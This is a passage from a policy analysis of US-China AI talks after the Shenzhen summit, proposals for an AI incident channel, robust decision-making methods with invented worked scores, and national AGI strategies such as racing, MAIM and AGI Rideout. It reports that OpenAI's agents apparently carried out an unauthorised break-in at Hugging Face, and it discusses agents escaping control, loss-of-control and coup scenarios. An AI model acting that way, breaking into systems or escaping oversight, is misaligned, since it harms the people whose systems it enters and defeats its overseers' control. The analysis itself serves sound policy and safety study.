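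Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that "we have to watch it". He and Xi then met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. It attributes these statements only to Xi and mentions no new agreement on AI.

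The Americans claimed more. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". This was a clear change from September. However, WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In the same briefing, Trump said he wanted China to buy only older American chips.

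Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit includes this. Taken literally, Bessent's statement would rule out weapons that both navies already use, such as automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Bessent also said, more narrowly, that AI should not authorise major military operations on its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement is enough.

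| Announced after Shenzhen | By whom | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Closer coordination on AI safety | Xi, in the Chinese account | Whether Trump agreed to anything specific |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump | Content, timing and scope |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

The military understanding covers more than the nuclear agreement of 2024, but the nuclear agreement is firmer because both governments included the commitment in their official accounts of the meeting. The military understanding could also require both governments to give up more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, and waiting for a human takes time. He also said that analysts lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios,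 negotiators can't easily say which decisions most need a human.

The leaders announced guardrails before the officials responsible for the details had met again. The officials' next round of dialogue was due after the summit. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for it and were preparing it through the trade talks. It is unclear whether the round went ahead or what resulted.

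### What an incident channel needs

A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home.

The Hugging Face attack shows why this is difficult. It took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have spent a week investigating an attack from an American company's systems while Washington truthfully said it knew nothing. A reporting rule would not have helped until OpenAI knew what had happened, so the company would also have needed to monitor its agents better.

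Existing incident-reporting rules differ in scope and deadline. Since January 2026, California has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state agency, usually within 15 days, but loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Chinese rules give most network operators four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, whether or not AI caused them. If an American warning depended on California's deadline, it could reach Beijing long after Chinese investigators had drawn their own conclusions.

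Next, the governments have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks one likely threshold is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold if it crossed the border, but perhaps not Chan's. Governments could overlook important warnings among minor ones if the threshold is low, but setting it high could delay the first message until after people have been hurt.

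An AI agreement could be modelled on one from 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The threshold depended mainly on the possible consequences, so each country had to warn the other even if it did not know the cause. The same rule would help with AI incidents because investigators may need weeks to establish whether a person or a machine was responsible.

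Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call the attack an accident. A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker would have no reason to send it.

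Triolo also suggests dedicated technical staff to interpret the messages, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. They would have to read logs, judge whether an agent was still active and tell the other side how to stop it. Their explanation might reveal an unrepaired security flaw or what an unreleased model can do, so Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Sisson thinks incidents that affect nuclear command or similar systems should reach both leaders quickly.

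Earlier channels often failed because nobody answered. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes fixed points of contact, agreed categories of incidents and emergency procedures so that technical staff could exchange facts even if their political leaders refused to speak.

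In mid-November 2026, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the plan also did not involve the private sector. This omission is serious because a company will usually be the first to see that its agents have escaped.

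### Did shared danger bring the two sides together?

The timing suggests it helped. The Trump administration showed little interest in the talks until Mythos alarmed it, and officials cited that alarm as the reason for reviving the talks. The agreement on an incident channel came two months after the Hugging Face attack and deals with the same kind of problem.

But relations between the two governments were improving for other reasons. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in December. They also agreed on tariff cuts and extended a trade truce, and the officials in charge of trade also ran the AI dialogue. A modest agreement on AI may have been one more thing to announce at a summit that both leaders wanted to call a success. Chan's explanation, that China became more willing to talk as it fell behind, also fits the timing. The nuclear agreement of 2024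 shows that the two countries could make a commitment that required little of either without any recent AI disaster.

The record is a poor test of the formal models by Root and by Abraham and colleagues, in which a large enough shared danger can make rivals give up sabotage or develop AI more carefully. Washington and Beijing agreed to exchange warnings, which neither model includes, and both refused to slow down. Their leaders may have thought the danger was too small to justify restraint, or they may have thought it was large but distrusted each other.

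The evidence that competition limited the talks is better, because both governments said so. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and Beijing objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. If Trump's joint guardrails turn into real limits on either country's AI, McGuire was too pessimistic. Competition is not the whole explanation, since Trump also objects to regulation in general and an agreement would be hard to verify even between friendlier countries.

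One sequence of events is not enough to separate these causes, but the next few months may help. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapses and the two governments still staff and use the incident channel, fear of AI is probably a reason in its own right. If the AI talks stop as soon as the trade talks do, they were probably a by-product of better relations.

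## Methods for choosing a policy when the odds are disputed

Governments have to set chip rules and budgets before anyone knows whether AGI is near or whether a lead in it would last. The usual method for choosing under uncertainty is to calculate expected value. An analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and recommends the option with the highest total.

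Consider a hypothetical emergency programme that costs 20 billion dollars and prevents losses of 100 billion if AGI arrives within five years, but achieves nothing otherwise. It is worth its cost if the chance of AGI within five years is above 20 per cent. Judging by their forecasts, the AI Futures team would pay for it, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who expect AGI much later, would not. A minister could average the forecasts, but the result would depend on how many forecasters with each view the ministry had invited.

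More evidence may not end the dispute soon. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) write that the parties to such a dispute may argue about projections and never get to solutions, or may settle on one projection and choose a plan that fails when events turn out differently.

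### Assumption-based planning

RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army revise its plans at the end of the Cold War, and Pavel and colleagues drew on it for their scenarios. Planners first list every assumption a written plan depends on, including unstated ones. They then identify the assumptions that could fail during the plan's lifetime and cause the plan to fail. For each, they choose a signpost that would show the assumption has failed, a shaping action that makes this less likely, and a hedging action that limits the damage.

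As an illustration, suppose the United States plans to tighten chip export controls to gain a year for safety testing.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| China cannot make enough advanced chips | A Chinese laboratory trains a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips | Tighten controls on chipmaking machines | Strengthen cyber defences at hospitals and power companies |
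| Little compute reaches China by smuggling or rental | Investigators find large clusters of banned chips | Hire more inspectors and make cloud companies identify customers | Plan for a lead of a few months |
| American companies use the extra year for testing | Testing periods shorten while the lead grows | Require testing by law | Draft powers to delay a release |

Planners could easily miss the assumption about American companies, because the plan appears to be about China. An outside group whose job is to defeat the plan may be more likely to notice it. The method improves a plan that a government already favours, but gives little help in choosing between rival plans.

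### Robust decision making

Robust decision making compares strategies across many possible futures. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed using computers to test strategies in hundreds to millions of scenarios to find a robust one, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it is the best in none.

1. The people involved in a decision propose strategies and agree on what they want to achieve and what they are unsure about.
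2. Analysts run each strategy through a computer model many times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure.
4. They revise the strategies to deal with those conditions, compare the costs of the revisions, and run the model again.

A water agency in Southern California used this method to test its 2005 plan, which had ignored climate change. According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan failed in about 120 of 200 simulated cases, meaning its costs were at least 20 per cent above the original best estimate. The high costs came from a combination of less rain, less rainwater reaching underground reserves, and larger climate effects on imported water than expected. The agency could therefore focus on that combination instead of arguing about which climate was most likely.

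The failures fell to about 30 when the agency kept the same early investments but checked supply and demand every five years and corrected any large gap. The agency chose this approach and added more water recycling and storage, which brought failures down to 25. Some local people who doubted climate change supported the plan too, because they did not have to accept a forecast first.

The method can also expose an assumption that the answer depends on. When Congress debated renewing federal terrorism insurance in 2007, two government agencies estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the programme would save them money at almost any other level of compensation.

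### A worked example with invented scores

Leaving out whether China is racing reduces Sullivan and Feldman's eight-world matrix to four futures, in which AI either reaches superintelligence or stays limited, and catching up is either hard or easy. Suppose a government can race to the frontier, concentrate on spreading existing AI, or hedge by doing some of both and preparing to shift. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

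| Strategy | Superintelligence, hard catch-up | Superintelligence, easy catch-up | Limited AI, hard catch-up | Limited AI, easy catch-up | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Spread existing AI | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Hedge | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Regret is the gap between a strategy's score in a given future and the best score available in that future. If AI stays limited and catch-up is easy, racing scores 2 and spreading existing AI scores 8, so a government that raced has a regret of 6. Spreading existing AI has a regret of 7 if superintelligence arrives and catch-up is hard. The hedge never has a regret above 2. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret would therefore hedge, and it would not need to assign a probability to any future.

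An expected-value calculation can show what someone would have to believe to prefer racing. Call the probability of superintelligence with hard catch-up p, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. Racing averages 10/3 across those three, so its expected score is

8p + (1 − p) × 10/3

This exceeds the hedge's 6 only when p is greater than 4/7, or about 57 per cent. That threshold assumes the other futures are equally likely. It falls to one-third if the only alternative is limited AI with hard catch-up, where racing still does fairly well, and rises to two-thirds if the only alternative is limited AI with easy catch-up. Two officials who put p at 5 and 30 per cent can therefore agree not to race.

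The hedge might fail if superintelligence arrives and catch-up is hard, perhaps because a country that kept its options open cannot move fast enough. If the hedge's score in that future falls from 6 to 1, its largest regret rises to 7, and racing becomes the better choice because its largest regret is only 6. If the other three futures are equally likely, the probability of that future needed to justify racing also falls, from 57 to about 28 per cent.

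The choice therefore depends on how well the hedge performs in the future with the highest stakes. In this example, it has to score more than 2 there for its largest regret to be smaller than that of racing. Officials who favour a hedge should be able to explain how it would work if a rival were months away from superintelligence, not only show that it does well in three milder futures.

Hedging also takes money and effort. Sarma and colleagues describe the common argument that preparing too little for AGI is worse than preparing too much, but warn that it can justify almost any precaution. Rules written for a danger that never comes may protect large companies from new competitors, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. If these drawbacks lowered the hedge's score by one point in every future, its largest regret would be 3, still well below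 that of the other options. In this example, a somewhat expensive hedge that works is much better than a cheap one that fails when it is most needed.

People may also disagree about the scores. Someone who thinks a race would probably end in loss of control might give racing a 3 even if superintelligence arrives and catch-up is hard. The hedge would then be the best choice in that scenario too. Lempert and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with each group's values. This would at least show whether the groups disagree about facts or about what they want.

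### Signposts and changing course

Robust strategies usually change as evidence arrives. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* tested the method on sustainable development and found that no fixed strategy was robust. A government that hedges therefore has to decide in advance what evidence would make it switch to racing or to concentrating on adoption.

Suppose an official considers the four futures equally likely. A signpost appears 80 per cent of the time when superintelligence with hard catch-up is coming, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it appears, the official's probability for that future should rise from 25 to 73 per cent, which is above the 57 per cent needed to prefer racing. If the signpost appeared 30 per cent of the time otherwise, the probability would reach only 47 per cent, and hedging would remain the better choice.

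A sceptical colleague who started at 10 per cent would reach 47 per cent after seeing the more reliable signpost, and 88 per cent after seeing a second, independent and equally reliable one. The two officials could agree now to switch policy when both signposts have appeared, even though they disagree about today's odds.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signposts that should lead planners to reconsider the view that AGI is far off. One would be AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and the other would be AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic put this share at about a quarter for its own research in August 2026.

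They also list five areas to watch: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic benefits, spending on compute, and abilities that matter for national security. None of these directly measures how fast rivals catch up, which matters as much as capability in the worked example. A government could track how many months Chinese developers take to match each new American model. If the lag fell from about seven months to two and stayed there, the government would have a reason to put more effort into adoption and defence.

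Sarma and colleagues caution against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single result has changed policy dramatically. Officials argue about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could fully foresee. A signpost should therefore start a review by a fixed date, with options ready to discuss.

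Tests can also quickly lose their value as signposts. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues described leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In September the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that the test's owner, Epoch AI, had declared its hardest tier saturated. A government that had planned to review its policy when models scored 50% might have had only a few months to do so before the test stopped being useful.

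Different policies need different signposts. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on a model's capabilities before its release, because a model that helps people design pathogens is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs and wages change, provided the government has already built the system to deliver it. Sarma and colleagues would fund research and training continuously, whatever the latest forecasts.

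### Little modelling of AGI so far

Very little published work applies robust decision making to AGI, and no study appears to have tested rival national strategies across a large set of simulated futures. RAND lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience as areas where it uses the method. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust when experts and officials are both sure to be surprised. He wants experts to use multiple models and develop robust solutions with the people affected. He makes a general case for the method in a period of rapid growth in human activity and does not test it on AGI.

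Two papers propose using robust decision making for AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies assume the company stays in control. Such a policy can stop one company from releasing a dangerous model, but adapts badly when conditions outside the company change. The paper offers robust decision making as an alternative. *Rebooting AI Governance* makes a similar proposal for governing AGI and superintelligence. Both papers argue for doing the analysis, so they cannot yet show which policies would perform well under it.

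One obstacle is building the computer model. The water agency's analysts knew roughly how rain becomes groundwater, but nobody knows how much an extra billion dollars of chips speeds up AI research, or how much that speedup strengthens an army. Analysts can run rival models and look for strategies that do well in all of them. Clancy and Naugle's diagram of chips, power and skilled workers could become one such model once it has numbers.

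Rivals also respond to policy. The worked example treats the four futures as fixed, but an American race might lead China to start racing or provoke an attack, which would change both the odds and the scores. A useful model would have to include several possible Chinese responses to each American strategy. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how soon AGI would arrive under different investment or diplomatic policies. An unconditional forecast, such as a 20 per cent chance of AGI by some date, gives a minister little help in judging whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

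### Objections to robustness as a rule

Much of this work relies on a rule that the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad call robust satisficing. It favours a strategy that does acceptably well in the widest range of futures over one that is best according to a single estimate. In *Tough enough?* (2022), they worry that the rule brings back the probabilities it was meant to avoid.

The worked example shows why. Suppose a score of 5 is acceptable and the hedge scores 1 if superintelligence arrives and catch-up is hard. The hedge is then acceptable in three of the four futures and racing in two, so the hedge wins. But an analyst might split superintelligence with hard catch-up into three versions, according to whether it arrives in 2028, 2030 or 2032. Racing now wins, because it is acceptable in four of six futures and the hedge in three. The result changed only because the analyst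 counted one possibility three times. Counting futures amounts to treating each one as equally likely.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a partial answer. Analysts can count the sets of probabilities that fit the evidence instead of counting futures. If the evidence is too thin to make any one set correct, analysts can weight the sets without saying how likely each is to be true. In an earlier working version of their paper, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) find the objection harder to escape when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

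Comparing largest regrets avoids the problem of splitting futures, but adding a policy that the rule rejects can change which of the other policies it picks. Suppose the original options also included a crash programme that scores 13 if superintelligence arrives and catch-up is hard, and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 8, so no government using this rule would choose it. But it raises the best available score in the future where it scores 13, which increases the hedge's largest regret from 2 to 7. Racing's largest regret stays at 6, so the rule now picks racing instead of the hedge.

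Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard of what is acceptable, especially for catastrophes. If every option led to nuclear war, the regret would be zero, but the war would still be a catastrophe. Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret because leaders want choices that will not look foolish later. Leaders do want that, but it is a weak reason to let national policy depend on an option nobody wants.

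Officials who use a fixed standard can still disagree about where to set it. If the standard is a score of 7, the hedge fails in every future, while racing and spreading existing AI each pass in one. Officials could at least debate the standard openly before seeing which strategy it favours.

The rule also has no record of success. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it is meant to improve decisions that play out over decades, so nobody can yet compare its results with those of other methods. The water agency's plan failed less often in a simulation, which is useful evidence about the plan but doesn't show that the simulation was accurate.

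Some of these objections matter less if officials use the method to understand a choice and then make the final decision on their own judgement. Lempert and his co-authors wrote in 2006, in a passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, that the method "does not determine the best strategy" and reduces a complicated problem to a few key trade-offs. Officials can use the worked example to see that the case for hedging depends on one score, without treating any rule as proof that hedging is right.

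### Which futures to include

An analyst can also change the result by adding or removing a future. Suppose again that the hedge scores 1 if superintelligence arrives and catch-up is hard, so racing has the smallest maximum regret. Now add a future in which racing provokes a war, where racing scores −5 and the other two strategies score 3. Racing's largest regret becomes 8, while the other two stay at 7. An analyst could discredit almost any policy by inventing a future in which it does very badly.

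In a discussion of *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, the author accepts this objection and agrees that very unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, but replies that researchers have developed methods for selecting relevant scenarios, though the selection still requires some judgement. Analysts can also search for counterexamples once a strategy looks robust, and let people who distrust the result propose other futures. If adding a single future reverses the recommendation, as the war does here, officials know what to investigate next. They can ask how likely racing is to provoke a war, which is a narrower question than how AGI will change the world.

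Leaving futures out is probably the greater danger. The four futures in the worked example, like the matrix they come from, do not distinguish a superintelligence that people can control from one they cannot.

### Choices that a government cannot reverse

Signposts are useful only if a government can still change course when they appear. If China had already gained a decisive advantage, an American decision to start racing would come too late. Evidence can also arrive slowly, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did. A government that learned of a change a year late and then needed another year to build data centres would complete its response two years after the change.

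This is a good argument against a hedge that consists mainly of waiting, but a much weaker one for racing, because racing can also be impossible to undo. A government cannot recall an AI system that has escaped its control, and a rival that has started a preventive war may not stop even if Washington offers to slow down.

A government can reduce the problem by doing the slow parts of a response early. It could approve sites and power connections for data centres, draft emergency contracts with AI companies, and prepare terms for a joint pause. It would then need less time to race or to stop. Officials could rehearse a switch in each direction and time it. If switching took 12 months and the best signpost gave six months' warning, they would have to find an earlier signpost, prepare more in advance or give up that hedge.

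## Proposed national strategies and the assumptions they rest on

Published strategies for AGI set out what a government should build, protect or negotiate, in much more detail than "race" or "hedge" implies. Each makes sense only given certain answers to the four disputed questions, which concern AI's capability, rivals' ability to catch up, China's aims and the value of a lead.

### A national race to AGI

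Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its democratic allies to reach superintelligence first. He predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because private laboratories could not protect their secrets from a determined state. The project would bring the best researchers together, guard the model weights and keep the largest data centres in the United States or allied countries.

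Situational Awareness argues that a "healthy lead" would give the democracies time to make superintelligence safe, as well as bargaining power. Once rivals saw that they could not win, Washington could offer them a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for limits on their own programmes.

The strategy works only if superintelligence is near, copying is hard, China is in the race or about to join it, and a lead is both decisive and long. Chinese models have been about seven months behind, and the top American companies have been within about two months of each other. A single company can hardly use its lead for safety work while its competitors keep going. Merging the American companies would remove this problem, which is probably the best argument for a state programme.

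*The Manhattan Trap* accepts these assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that they make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. It might hold back if it did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or expected to win the race itself. But advocates of racing assume that states understand the stakes, a project of that size would be very hard to hide, and a rival that expects to win must be close behind.

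Katzke and Futerman describe two further dangers that remain even if nobody attacks. The first is that the builders could lose control of the AI. Rivals could keep up with slow progress, so only an extremely fast rise in capability would give one state a decisive advantage, and a fast rise would be the hardest to control. The second is that, if the builders did keep control, a coup would become much easier, because the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of their own country.

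The same paper explains why a government might race anyway. Suppose American leaders believe that racing carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, while holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which they consider just as bad. Racing then carries half the risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent would make holding back the less risky option, so the case against racing depends heavily on whether such an agreement is possible.

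Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement between rival states would be unstable, at least when the race is close, because a state that broke it could reach superintelligence before anyone responded. Advocates of racing could also argue that Beijing may not feel threatened yet, since Chinese officials seemed to take AGI less seriously in 2024 than American officials did. That might give the United States a long head start, but Beijing would quickly feel threatened if Washington announced a national project.

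The danger to democracy is a weaker objection to a state programme in particular, because a private company with superintelligence would be just as powerful and probably less supervised. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, rivals have less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race.

### MAIM and its three parts

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to monopolise superintelligence, and they want to use that threat as a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power makes clear that it will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. It would start with spying and covert interference in training runs. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres.

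The second part of their strategy is nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, for example by tracking where chips go. The third, competitiveness, includes making more chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan would do less damage.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to attack before its rival has done so. Mazarr argues in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation.

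In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference. They point out that sabotage stops a project whether or not the victim learns who did it, so MAIM can work without retaliation or proof of guilt. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can build a system they can verify.

The strategy assumes that a lead would be decisive, or at least that leaders believe it would be, because otherwise nobody would risk a war over it. It also assumes that catching up is hard, because a state that could copy its rival would rather wait than risk a war.

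### Whether anyone could see a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that runs without people. A government would have to notice when a rival reached that point.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) lists reasons to doubt that states could monitor their rivals' AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Satellite photographs of data centres don't reveal better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, often at several sites, and a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide or misreport its progress. Spies who could follow a rival's progress closely could also steal its work, so neither side would readily tolerate the other's spying. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers,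 which published both this criticism and his reply.

METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the critics. Even with internal data and interviews, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from outside, in time to act on it.

False alarms would be common even with good spies. Suppose one in 50 suspicious projects is a real bid for superintelligence. If an agency recognises 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly raises the alarm over 10 per cent of the others, only about 16 per cent of its alarms are correct. The agency would have to cut its false-alarm rate to below about 1.8 per cent for most of its alarms to be correct.

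Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying exactly where the line is, and no rival has tested them. This is a reasonable point, but someone who attacks a power grid knows they are doing it, while a company that gradually hands over its research to AI, as Anthropic seems to be doing, may not know when it has crossed the line.

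The speed of recursion also matters. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act, as IAPS also argues. If it took days or weeks, each side might strike earlier to be safe.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Frontier data centres are hard to hide underground because they are huge and give off a great deal of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have weak security and that the best chips come through a fragile supply chain. Mazarr argues that the same industry contains hundreds of targets, and that neither country could destroy them in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

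Both descriptions could be accurate. A state can corrupt a rival's training run or cut off its supply of a component, which may delay the rival by months. Such sabotage is much less likely to end a programme whose staff and model weights survive, and the state would have to succeed again each time the rival recovered.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a further problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its programme, and a state that ignores the threat loses its programme only if the sabotage works. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, G the gain from reaching superintelligence, L any loss beyond the programme itself, and K the cost of protecting it. Compared with stopping, going ahead is worthwhile if

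(1 − s)G > sL + K

If L and K are zero, a state should continue even when sabotage has a 99 per cent chance of success. If G is 100 and s is 90 per cent, the left side is 10. Either protection that cost more than 10 or a loss of 12 (0.9 × 12 = 10.8) would then deter the state. A country whose AI data centres also serve its banks and hospitals has a larger L, so sabotage threatens it more.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that K is large. A state that wanted to ignore the threat would have to spend money and assign engineers to protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. That is plausible, although slowing a rival achieves less than deterring it.

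The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours an international halt to frontier AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares MAIM with standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clear red line and a believable threat, and concludes that it does not yet meet them. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* makes a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence, where the red line, a nuclear attack, is unmistakable.

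### Whether sabotage would escalate

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear that the two powers would watch each other's laboratories "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that a misunderstanding could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They think an agreed ladder of responses, regular talks and inspections would make attacks less likely than improvisation would.

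Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that states will prepare to sabotage each other whatever analysts recommend. In a single round of Root's game, sabotage is each side's best choice. But a public doctrine might make attacks seem more acceptable, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to become more tolerant of such attacks.

The comparison with attacks on Iran's nuclear programme is not reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The cyber example also weakens the case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If the United States might answer an attack on its power grid with nuclear weapons, China would take a terrible risk by cutting the power to an American data centre. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest for limited, secret sabotage that buys time and weakest for open strikes.

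### AGI Rideout

Under Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry hard to disable and prepare to counter whatever new weapons AI gives its rivals, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. An enemy would then have less to gain from a first strike, and American leaders would have less reason to panic if the country fell behind.

According to the anonymous blog post *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the paper proposes a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures quickly and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office would coordinate the work.

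Rideout depends on AGI's military benefits arriving slowly enough for defenders to respond, but not on a particular date for AGI or on China's aims. The blog's main objection is that a self-improving AI might widen the gap faster than any agency could act, in which case riding out the transition would only postpone defeat.

Fearon's work supplies the best answer, which is that a state that keeps a secure nuclear second strike can survive a long period of inferiority in other weapons. This is more convincing for hardware, which takes years to build, than for a cyber weapon that a rival could use the day it was ready.

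The *Analytical Evaluation Report* also argues that there is a contradiction between RAND's critics of MAIM, who doubt that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI, and Rideout, who relies on spies to spot dangerous applications. Spotting applications does seem easier, because an army usually has to test and deploy a weapon before it can rely on it. The blog's argument about cost is stronger. Spare data centres, dispersed sites and protected staff are expensive, and money spent on them can't go into research.

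MAIM and Rideout give opposite advice about protecting data centres, so a government can't fully follow both. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals see it as escalation, because sabotage works as a deterrent only while it remains possible. Frelinger and Mueller want states to protect them because protection makes an attack pointless.

### Mutual restraint and assurance

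Mazarr's proposed strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. To support this promise, the United States would collect much better intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and strengthen the whole of society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

The strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. An AI might transform software while progress in biology still depended on slow experiments. There would then be no single month in which one country could come to dominate, so leaders would see less reason to strike.

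Either government could break a promise without penalty, and Mazarr concedes that the two trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. The arrangement therefore depends mostly on resilience, because a promise not to attack is easier to believe when an attack would probably fail. He also accepts that a single dramatic threshold, or the belief in one, could undo the arrangement.

In an essay that mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, Mazarr expected a long chain of dangerous AI incidents, the first possibly within months. The break-in at Hugging Face that July fits his forecast and supports his case for resilience, but it is weak evidence about whether progress will stay gradual. Mueller co-wrote AGI Rideout and, with Mazarr, the RAND critique of MAIM, so the two resilience strategies come from a small group and their agreement is not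 independent confirmation.

### Counting what is left after accidents

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) asks what a country gains from AI after accounting for the damage AI causes. It builds on RAND's division of the contest into five races. In the first four, countries compete to develop AGI, adopt AI across the economy, supply it to the rest of the world, and use it in their armed forces and intelligence services. In the fifth, they try to avoid cutting safety so far that they cause a disaster.

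Jackson expects accidents to be routine. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct a mistake. AI agents add speed and unpredictable behaviour to systems that already fit this description. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

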